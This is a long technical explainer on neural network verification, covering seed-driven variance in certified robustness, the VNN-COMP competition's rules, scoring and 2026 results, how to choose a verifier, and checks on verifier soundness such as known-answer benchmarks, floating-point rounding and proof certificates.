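Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same training procedure produces a different network when the seed changes. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group only the seed differed, and training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes for each property.

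The ten networks trained on digits were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At radius 0.007, however, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst seed reached 83 points across the radii tested. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points in accuracy and up to 11.8 points in certified robustness.

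Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of at most 9.85 points, all without confidence intervals, and conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao trained their own networks only for accuracy, which leaves the tightness of the bounds largely to chance, while many of the 11 papers are about training methods that control it. When De Palma and colleagues repeated certified training three more times at 8/255, using a method closely related to MTL-IBP, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was only 0.29 points. However, they repeated training only in this setting and not at 2/255, where proofs depend much more on case splitting.

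When a developer submits one network for approval, its proofs hold whatever random seed was used to train it, because they concern that network's exact weights. They do not carry over to a retrained version, even one with the same design, data and accuracy. A certified accuracy from a published paper or an earlier training run therefore cannot replace verifying the file that will go into the product.

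An applicant could train ten networks from different seeds and submit the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for the Mars images it fell to 0.311 at one radius, though chance could explain part of that because each half had only 50 images. Even so, the score used to select a network will tend to overstate how it does on new images. Selecting a seed is defensible if the applicant then measures certified accuracy on images that played no part in training or selection, and tells the authority how many networks it tried.

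### Design choices that make proof easier

A small controller may not need certified training. The ACAS Xu networks predate these methods, but in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 of the competition's queries about them. Image networks usually have to give up some accuracy to be verifiable.

The simplest way to make a network easier to verify is to require robustness only to smaller input changes. Reducing the maximum change from 8/255 to 2/255 raises the certified accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 networks from 35.49 to 66.04 per cent, but the guarantee then covers changes only a quarter as large. Keeping the network narrow also helps. At 2/255, choosing the standard network over the wide one cut the number of undecided images by more than half but lowered accuracy by 1.83 points. Using ReLU as the only nonlinearity keeps case splitting exact, but it rules out attention layers and the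 designs that depend on them.

Designers can also penalize large weights, which keeps intervals narrow but limits what the network can learn. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that carefully reducing such restrictions is crucial, especially at large radii. It also found that certified networks have sparser activations (more of their neurons output zero), which probably leaves fewer neurons to split. Different certified networks share many of their mistakes, which probably limits how much of the lost accuracy a vote among several networks could recover.

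Some designs build robustness into the structure of the network. One of them, SortNet, reached 54.84 per cent accuracy and 40.39 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, both higher than the MTL-IBP network of De Palma and colleagues. At 2/255 it reached 67.72 and 56.94 per cent, well below MTL-IBP.

Another way to recover accuracy is to train two networks, though this requires a second training run. De Palma first trains a "teacher" against attacks, which makes it more accurate than a certified network but hard to verify. A "student" of the same design is then trained with a certified loss and an extra penalty for differing from the teacher in the inputs to the last layer. The students achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy than networks trained with certified training alone, and verifiers could prove far more about them than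 about their teachers.

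## Choosing a verifier with the help of VNN-COMP

An engineer who has a trained network and a written property must choose a verifier, the program that will try to prove that the network satisfies the property. Published papers are a poor guide because dozens appear every year, and many introduce a new verifier together with new test problems, so researchers can tune one to the other. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that practitioners were finding it increasingly difficult to decide which tool to use.

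### How a round works

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network in an ONNX file, a property in a VNN-LIB file and a time limit. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so its designer might choose six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. The organisers do not apply this rule strictly, and one benchmark in 2026 had a total of 15 hours.

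In the final, the organisers run every tool on machines rented from Amazon, using scripts the teams supply to install and start it. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with a graphics processor but fewer virtual processors. All three cost about the same to rent, so the contest compares what the tools achieve on a similar budget. Some tools take ten seconds longer than others to start, so the organisers adjust the time limits.

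Both research groups and companies propose benchmarks, and since 2022 a company has been able to do so without entering a tool. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Proposers also supply a script that generates new instances from a random seed, so teams can tune their tools to a benchmark in advance but not to the exact instances used in the final evaluation.

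The teams then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams want it scored, and otherwise the extended track if at least one does. Each track has its own ranking, and the regular one determines a tool's official place. Teams presumably vote for benchmarks that their own tools can handle, which would push unusual properties into the extended track. In 2026 the extended track included the benchmarks that compare two runs of an ACAS Xu network or two versions of it.

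### From 2020 to 2026

According to its website, VNN-COMP traces back to a 2019 workshop. The first round, in 2020, had eight teams and five benchmarks but no winner. The teams used their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could fairly compare the results.

In 2021 the organisers introduced the standard file formats and the rented machines, and twelve teams took part. When tools disagreed about an instance that year, the organisers treated the majority answer as correct. In 2022 they dropped the vote and required any tool that reported a counterexample to produce it. They also automated the testing, which let them run twelve benchmarks, with networks of up to 140 million parameters (weights and biases).

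The two tracks date from 2024, when eight teams competed on 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025. Eight teams also entered that year, but one withdrew. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, with two each from Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University. There were 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended benchmarks with 245.

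The number of benchmarks has therefore grown much faster than the number of teams. In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues noted that more and more teams registered without submitting a tool. They suspected that the work of supporting so many kinds of network deterred teams.

The leading tools have also become more alike. Every team used ordinary processors in 2020, but the top three tools in 2022 all ran on machines with graphics processors and relied on branch and bound. In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on machines with graphics processors. α,β-CROWN has won every round since 2021.

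### Ten points for a right answer, minus 150 for a wrong one

A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100:

points = 10 × (right answers) − 150 × (wrong answers)

score = 100 × points / (points of the best tool).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. Tool A answers 90 correctly and leaves 10 undecided, which earns 900 points. Tool B answers 96 correctly, gets one wrong and leaves three undecided. It earns 960 points for the correct answers and loses 150 for the wrong one, for a total of 810. If no other tool earns more than 900 points, Tool A's benchmark score is 100 and Tool B's is 90.

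The penalty is harsh for a contest but mild by the standards of safety engineering. A tool that is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive whenever p is above 93.75 per cent. A developer who is 95 per cent sure of an unsat answer would therefore gain points on average by reporting it, although one false proof in twenty would be intolerable in a safety file. The incentive to guess is even stronger in practice, because a false proof is usually penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

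Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how many instances it has. One controller benchmark has only 12 instances, so each is worth 8.3 points to a tool that solves them all. The safeNLP benchmark, in which small networks classify sentences, divides the same 100 points among 1,080 instances, so each is worth less than a tenth of a point.

A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so NeuralSAT scored 0 on safeNLP, where its 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones added up to −3,270 points. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP. Its overall score would then have risen from 1725.5 to 1814.7, putting it in third place, just above PyRAT's 1813.6.

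### The results of 2026

Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track, where the maximum score was 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
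| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because anyone can check a counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, had a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The penalties wiped out its score on every benchmark it entered, although it also produced 254 correct proofs.

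α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also took all 600 available points in the extended track, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Of the 209 regular instances that it failed to solve, all but three concerned networks that classify images or detect objects in them. For small controllers with a handful of inputs, by contrast, the best tools now solve nearly everything in the competition.

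α,β-CROWN had won in 2025 with 1566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1430.2 and PyRAT with 1228.4. These totals are lower mainly because 16 regular benchmarks allowed a maximum of 1,600. As a share of the maximum, α,β-CROWN went from 97.9 per cent in 2025 to 97.7 per cent in 2026, and PyRAT from 76.8 to 75.6 per cent. This does not mean that the tools stopped improving. Each year's scores are relative to that year's best tool, and the benchmarks change too.

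NeuralSAT finished last of eight one year, second the next and fourth the year after. Between the second and third of those years, its score fell from 89.4 to 71.9 per cent of the maximum, although the reports for both years list the same version of its code. If that is correct, the tool did not get worse, and its score fell because the benchmarks, rivals and rules had changed. An engineer who simply followed the ranking would have rejected NeuralSAT in 2024 and probably considered it in 2025.

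### A verifier written by a language model

Vibecheck, which came second in both tracks, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which a language model writes, runs and corrects programs. Its name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and letting a language model write the code. Vibecheck combines known methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. It also has a branch-and-bound solver, which runs on graphics processors and which its developers call "maybe new".

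The organisers counted no wrong answers from Vibecheck, and it solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, which has competed for years, solved fewer than half as many, partly because its developers entered it in only half of the regular benchmarks.

Vibecheck's success suggests that most of the regular track requires published methods and careful programming rather than new ideas, and that the programming now takes little effort. But the language model had expert direction, and someone without that expertise might not have done the same. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, has designed several of its benchmarks and knows the methods well.

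The competition also suits coding models unusually well, because the benchmarks are public and a developer can measure after each change whether the tool solves more of them. A tool developed this way may be better adapted to these benchmarks than to an engineer's own network, as may any verifier tuned for the contest.

Vibecheck fell clearly behind on some of the harder problems. It solved 33 of the 60 instances from image networks with certified training, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN, and found 22 counterexamples for the road-sign networks, compared with 36. On these two benchmarks alone, it scored 52 points fewer than the winner.

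The verifier's clean record counts in its favour, but the correct answer to most instances is unknown. An engineer would want to know how thoroughly people have reviewed its code before relying on its proofs for a product. The same is true of verifiers written by people.

### A plain baseline that solves almost half

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, another of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to find out how well simple methods perform. It only searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without case splits, and it ran on the machine without a graphics processor. It still solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46 per cent, and finished ahead of four other tools.

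SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Its share of counterexamples was so high largely because of safeNLP, where both tools found 662. On the remaining benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345, about two-thirds as many as α,β-CROWN. An engineer can therefore expect a simple search to expose many false properties, but will often need case splits to prove the true ones.

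Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that had become too easy to separate good verifiers from basic ones. MalBeWare, whose networks classify malicious software, is a clear example, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances and tied for second place. The benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, are at the other extreme. α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties on them, respectively, while SuperSimple proved none.

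Those zeros are largely a result of how the benchmarks were made. Their designers removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple was unlikely to prove the rest. A real project still includes the easy properties, so a basic tool may settle far more than 46 per cent of them all. It makes sense to run such a tool first and keep the more complicated verifiers for the properties it leaves undecided.

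However, a simple design does not guarantee correct answers. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU, a benchmark made from logic puzzles with known solutions, and scored 0 there despite giving 65 correct answers.

### What a place in the ranking can predict

In the competition, a tool's own developers choose its settings. A leading verifier usually has several modes, each with many adjustable parameters, and the choice can greatly affect its performance. The rules allow different settings for each benchmark, and Brix and colleagues add in their review that in practice teams could even choose settings for each network based on its statistics. An engineer who runs the same tool with its default settings may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no such tuning, an advantage that does not count in the ranking.

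A benchmark may also overrepresent hard instances, so the share that a tool solves can understate its success on ordinary properties. The certified-training benchmark uses the six image networks on which α,β-CROWN had left about 5 per cent of properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen chose 60 instances for the competition, 18 from the undecided properties and another 18 from those that had taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 37 per cent of the 60 in the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per instance. An engineer who read only that result would greatly overestimate how many properties of such a network will stay undecided.

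Filtering can also make scores misleading. On the benchmark for vision transformers (image networks built from attention layers), the organisers credited ACT with proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers had removed most instances for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so a program that answered "unsat" every time would also have scored 100.

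ACT may have better bounds for transformers. But it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, seven of them on one with only 72 instances, so its 200 proofs need independent checks before anyone relies on them.

Most of the networks are small. The two vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ViT-Base, a common full-size design, has 86 million parameters. For an object-detection benchmark, the designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. The main exception is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Success with a large network therefore means little until the engineer has checked how large a set of inputs each property covers.

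Time limits in the regular track average about 141 seconds, and the limit for safeNLP is 20. A company that needs one proof for a product can let a verifier run for days, so a tool that times out in the contest might still succeed. Other users need fast answers to thousands of easy questions, but the organisers have awarded no points for speed since 2024. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, nnenum, which finished eleventh overall, took 0.99 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 2.37.

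The total also favours tools that accept many kinds of network, because a tool scores nothing on a benchmark that it cannot enter. Bright, from the University of Kent, supports only ReLU networks with fully connected layers or convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image. Its developers entered it in 11 regular benchmarks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, had results on 19 and finished two places higher, but Bright scored at least as high as NNV on all 11 benchmarks that Bright entered. Bright therefore looks like a better choice than NNV for a network that it supports.

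Teams can also propose benchmarks that suit their own tools. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. On LSNC-ReLU, which tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while no other tool solved more than nine. This result would be expected if the benchmark suited α,β-CROWN, but teams do not always do well on benchmarks they propose. CORA's team proposed one with short time limits, and seven other tools beat CORA on it.

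### Whether one verifier is enough

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) compares verifiers from a practitioner's point of view. The study tested several verifiers on local robustness problems for 79 networks, without having the developers adapt each tool to the problems. No verifier was best on all problems. Some tools solved instances that others could not, so a portfolio of several verifiers that share the work could do better than any one of them.

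The 2026 results seem to contradict this, since α,β-CROWN led or tied for the lead on almost every benchmark. However, the Leiden group tested older versions, and in the competition each tool runs with settings its developers chose for the task. With such settings, a portfolio would probably solve only a little more than α,β-CROWN alone. It is likely to help more on an unfamiliar network, where nobody knows the best settings for any tool.

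There is also a technical reason to expect verifiers to have different weaknesses. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built problems with known answers and measured several sources of difficulty in each. They tested five leading verifiers and found that different problems strained different parts of verification, such as computing tight bounds or searching through cases. If one verifier fails on a problem because its bounds are too loose, another that computes bounds differently may still solve it.

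### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to find the benchmark that most resembles the engineer's problem. The number of inputs and the types of layer matter most, because they determine which methods can work. The next most important factors are the type of property, the size of the input set, and whether the network had certified training. For example, the vancomycin dosing controller has five inputs and 192 ReLUs, so the closest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a pilot advisory network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, even though the applications differ.

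The engineer should then read the results for that benchmark and ignore the total. These are the numbers of instances solved on seven of the regular benchmarks in 2026:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (turn advisories) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
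| ML4ACOPF (electricity grids) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
| MalBeWare (malicious software) | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 33 |
| Certified training (photographs) | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| Vision transformers (photographs) | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | 0 |

For the vancomycin controller, the first row leaves at least three tools, and practical matters can decide between them. PyRAT is closed-source, with a free licence for academic research only. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some problems, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB, which is also commercial. For a controller whose stability is in question, the second row leaves only two candidates, which could not have been predicted from PyRAT's third place overall.

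Wrong answers on the chosen benchmark and the split between proofs and counterexamples deserve as much attention as the number of instances solved. On the road-sign benchmark, for instance, α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of the instances, but all its answers were counterexamples, so that figure should not encourage a carmaker who hopes to prove such a network robust.

The competition also provides useful starting settings, because teams publish the scripts they used. An engineer can begin with the scripts for the most similar benchmark and try them on a few dozen of the project's own properties. α,β-CROWN's developers ask users to install the main version of the tool, because the competition version exists only to reproduce the competition results. The organisers have published their evaluation platform, which lets a company run the whole comparison on its own server.

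If no benchmark resembles the company's network, the company can propose one based on that network. The developers of a dozen verifiers may then spend weeks tuning their tools to it. However, the network becomes public, which some companies will not accept.

Finally, the engineer should run two tools that work differently. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on linear bounds, so PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, or NNV, which uses star sets, would be a good second tool. SuperSimple would not, because it computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, and an error in that library could affect both. Vibecheck's suitability is less clear. Its code is new, but it uses many of the same methods, and the language model that wrote it may have been trained on the published code of older verifiers.

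Running a second verifier can also reveal a property so close to the limit that neither answer can be trusted. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in the 2026 extended track has 50 instances. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance earned full points for both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when a counterexample misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001. An engineer who ran only α,β-CROWN would have recorded that property as proved, without learning that another verifier had found an input very close to violating it.

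## Checking that a "verified" answer is true

An unsat answer can be false for two unrelated reasons. The verifier may have a bug, or it may be right about the network as a mathematical function while the chip in the product rounds its numbers and so computes a slightly different function. A proof in a safety file provides little assurance until someone has considered both possibilities.

### Bugs in verifiers

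In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traces its last-minute bug to the code that processes counterexamples before output, so the tool may have found real counterexamples but reported them incorrectly. Running the network on a reported counterexample exposes such an error immediately. An equally small bug in the code that computes bounds could produce false proofs, which no routine check would catch.

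The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances of that benchmark, finding 418 properties true (unsat) and 662 false (sat). NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of its errors can concern true properties and at least 58 must concern false ones. In each of those 58 cases, it either reported a false property as proved, which is a serious fault, or submitted a counterexample that did not work, which is only a nuisance. The organisers have put the individual results online, and they are worth checking before adopting the tool.

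Contests can also miss false proofs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that in 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every property in the vision-transformer benchmark as proved. No other tool could produce a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the result. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. In 2026, the organisers credited ACT with 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark.

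### Test problems with known answers

Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks whose counterexamples they knew in advance. They start from an input x₀ with a known label, pick a random point within ε of it, and assign that point a wrong label. One part of the training loss rewards the wrong label at the planted point, and the other part, adversarial training, removes mistakes that an attack can find elsewhere within ε of x₀. These aims conflict, and attacks find the planted point easily if the network scores the wrong label far above the others, so the loss stops rewarding the margin beyond a set size. After training, they discard every planted point that a stronger attack finds or that the network classifies correctly. Half of the original inputs have no planted point, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

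A verifier that returns unsat for a property with a planted counterexample is certainly wrong. Zhou and colleagues used 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The competition now includes a benchmark based on this idea, with 60 instances in 2026. SuperSimple's standard attack found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The organisers counted eight errors by NeuralSAT and one by α,β-CROWN, its only error in the regular track. To their credit, α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark.

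SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, uses 3-SAT puzzles to create verification problems with known answers. Manino generated 50 random puzzles that have a solution and 50 that have none, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and converted each into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The conversion is similar to the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. The second is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. The property file specifies y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so the correct answer is sat exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

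Four tools answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly in 2026. One of them was NeuralSAT, so a perfect score on SAT ReLU does not rule out errors on SoundnessBench. The competition's version of SoundnessBench uses only two simple ReLU networks, whereas the original collection also covers vision transformers and the non-linear functions sigmoid and tanh. An engineer who wants to verify a transformer should therefore run the original. The organisers name scoring tools against the known answers as something to explore, but they have not yet done it, so a false proof in 2026 could still escape a penalty if no tool produced a counterexample.

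Developers can look for bugs without any special benchmark. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the network's internal values with the bounds ACT has computed. A value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong. The check is useful, but ACT still gave ten wrong answers in the competition.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers. Chips store each number with a fixed number of digits and round after almost every operation. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so near 100 million the representable numbers lie 8 apart and adding 1 changes nothing. In this format,

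(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

The order of additions therefore affects the result. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. It can also vary from one run to the next.

A property that holds in real arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds its calculations. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less computation. In real arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a 32-bit counterexample in which x increases from 15 to about 15.00000286 and the result drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. Adding 1 moves the denominator just past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up, which lowers the result.

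Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They built digit-reading networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and used them to test eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. One network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at another. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four tests.

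One of the two tests that all eight failed can be questioned, because the hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight software and hardware settings that Szász and colleagues tried. They reply that nobody can list every order of operations a complex device might use, so a practically sound verifier has to cover them all. The other test is harder to dismiss, since the behaviour appeared when the network ran at a different precision. Running the verifier with more digits would not have helped, because it would describe the real-number network more exactly, and the product does not run that network.

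These networks were malicious by design, and the danger looks much smaller for ordinary ones. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false robustness certificates on three normally trained image classifiers and found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual radii, the search found no ordinary digital image that refuted a certificate. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search then refuted 0.25 per cent of the certificates on the digit classifier and 7.9 per cent on the CIFAR-10 classifier, and it may have missed others. A company that trained its own network has little reason to worry about rounding unless a property holds only narrowly. Buying a network is riskier, because a certifier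 that assumes real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish normally trained weights from weights altered in this way.

### When machines disagree about a counterexample

Rounding also affects the counterexamples that support a sat result. In November 2025, Wu told VNN-COMP participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another (*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for numerical differences and one with a small tolerance. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two sets.

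Even a small tolerance can change the property being checked. The toy brake controller's command never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the rules let an input overshoot its range by 0.0001, the point (1.0001, 0.5) gives 1.0002 and counts as a counterexample to a true property. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

Since 2026 the input has had to lie exactly within the stated range. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that answered unsat loses points. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that answered unsat lose no points for it.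 This is why both answers received credit on the adaptive cruise control instance.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference program also rounds and another version might give a different result in a borderline case. An engineer building a product has no special reason to rely on the competition's program or its tolerance, and should run a borderline counterexample on the device itself and decide in physical units whether the difference matters. On the toy controller's scale, 0.0001 is 0.01% of full braking, but the same difference can change a classifier's label when its two best scores are almost equal.

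### Verifying the code, or allowing for its rounding

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run, with its actual number formats and order of operations. General software verifiers for the language C can do this in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes a test of eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11 per cent of the problems and incorrect ones for 3 per cent, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and many had no model of C library functions such as tanh. Supplying code for those functions barely helped. Most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test set appeared,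 so they may improve further. For now, this approach suits a single critical function better than a whole network.

A verifier can also guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds are then slightly looser but cannot exclude the true real-number value. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound in this respect on ordinary processors. In 2026 they entered it in the competition on a machine with a graphics processor, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results there.

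Outward rounding alone does not ensure that interval bounds cover the deployed network, but Szász and colleagues prove that they do if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the device. The device must then always use the same order, which may mean giving up some of the speed of parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where designers can limit the rounding error in advance.

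### Proofs that a small program can check

A third remedy keeps the existing verifier but has it produce a proof certificate for an unsat answer, and a separate program checks that certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

The toy controller shows what such a certificate contains. To prove that the braking command never exceeds 1.2, the verifier split the problem into three cases. For each case the certificate lists which inequalities to add together and what to multiply them by:

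- ReLU 1 off: the upper line for ReLU 2 gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1.
- ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 off: y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
- Both on: y = 2x₁ − 1. Adding twice x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1.

Each result contradicts y > 1.2, which a counterexample would need. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier may have to search for a long time to find them, but the checker only has to add, multiply and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a numerical error led the verifier to a false unsat, the check fails for the affected case and the user gets a warning.

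The main drawback of certificates is their size. A certificate has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample is a single input, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. A method that always produced short certificates would settle a major open question in computer science (whether NP equals coNP), and may be impossible. In practice, certificates use a lot of memory. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, add that users have to switch off some of a verifier's speed-ups because they do not work with proof production. They propose proving the property on a smaller, simplified network and then linking that proof to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes unnecessary steps from the proof. Its best method made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average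 and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, people then need to trust only the checker. Marabou's first checker was built into Marabou, written in C++, and subject to rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, along with proofs that the checking method is correct. The extra assurance makes checking slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users make checking faster but less reliable by using unverified data structures or accepting parts of a certificate unchecked. An auditor should therefore ask which mode produced the approval.

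Few verifiers produce certificates so far. Ladner and colleagues note that research in this area is growing, citing *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026) among other work, and name compulsory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. Even a perfect certificate of this kind applies to the network as computed with exact real numbers, so it guards against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding errors in the deployed network.

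### Certifiers with proofs of their own

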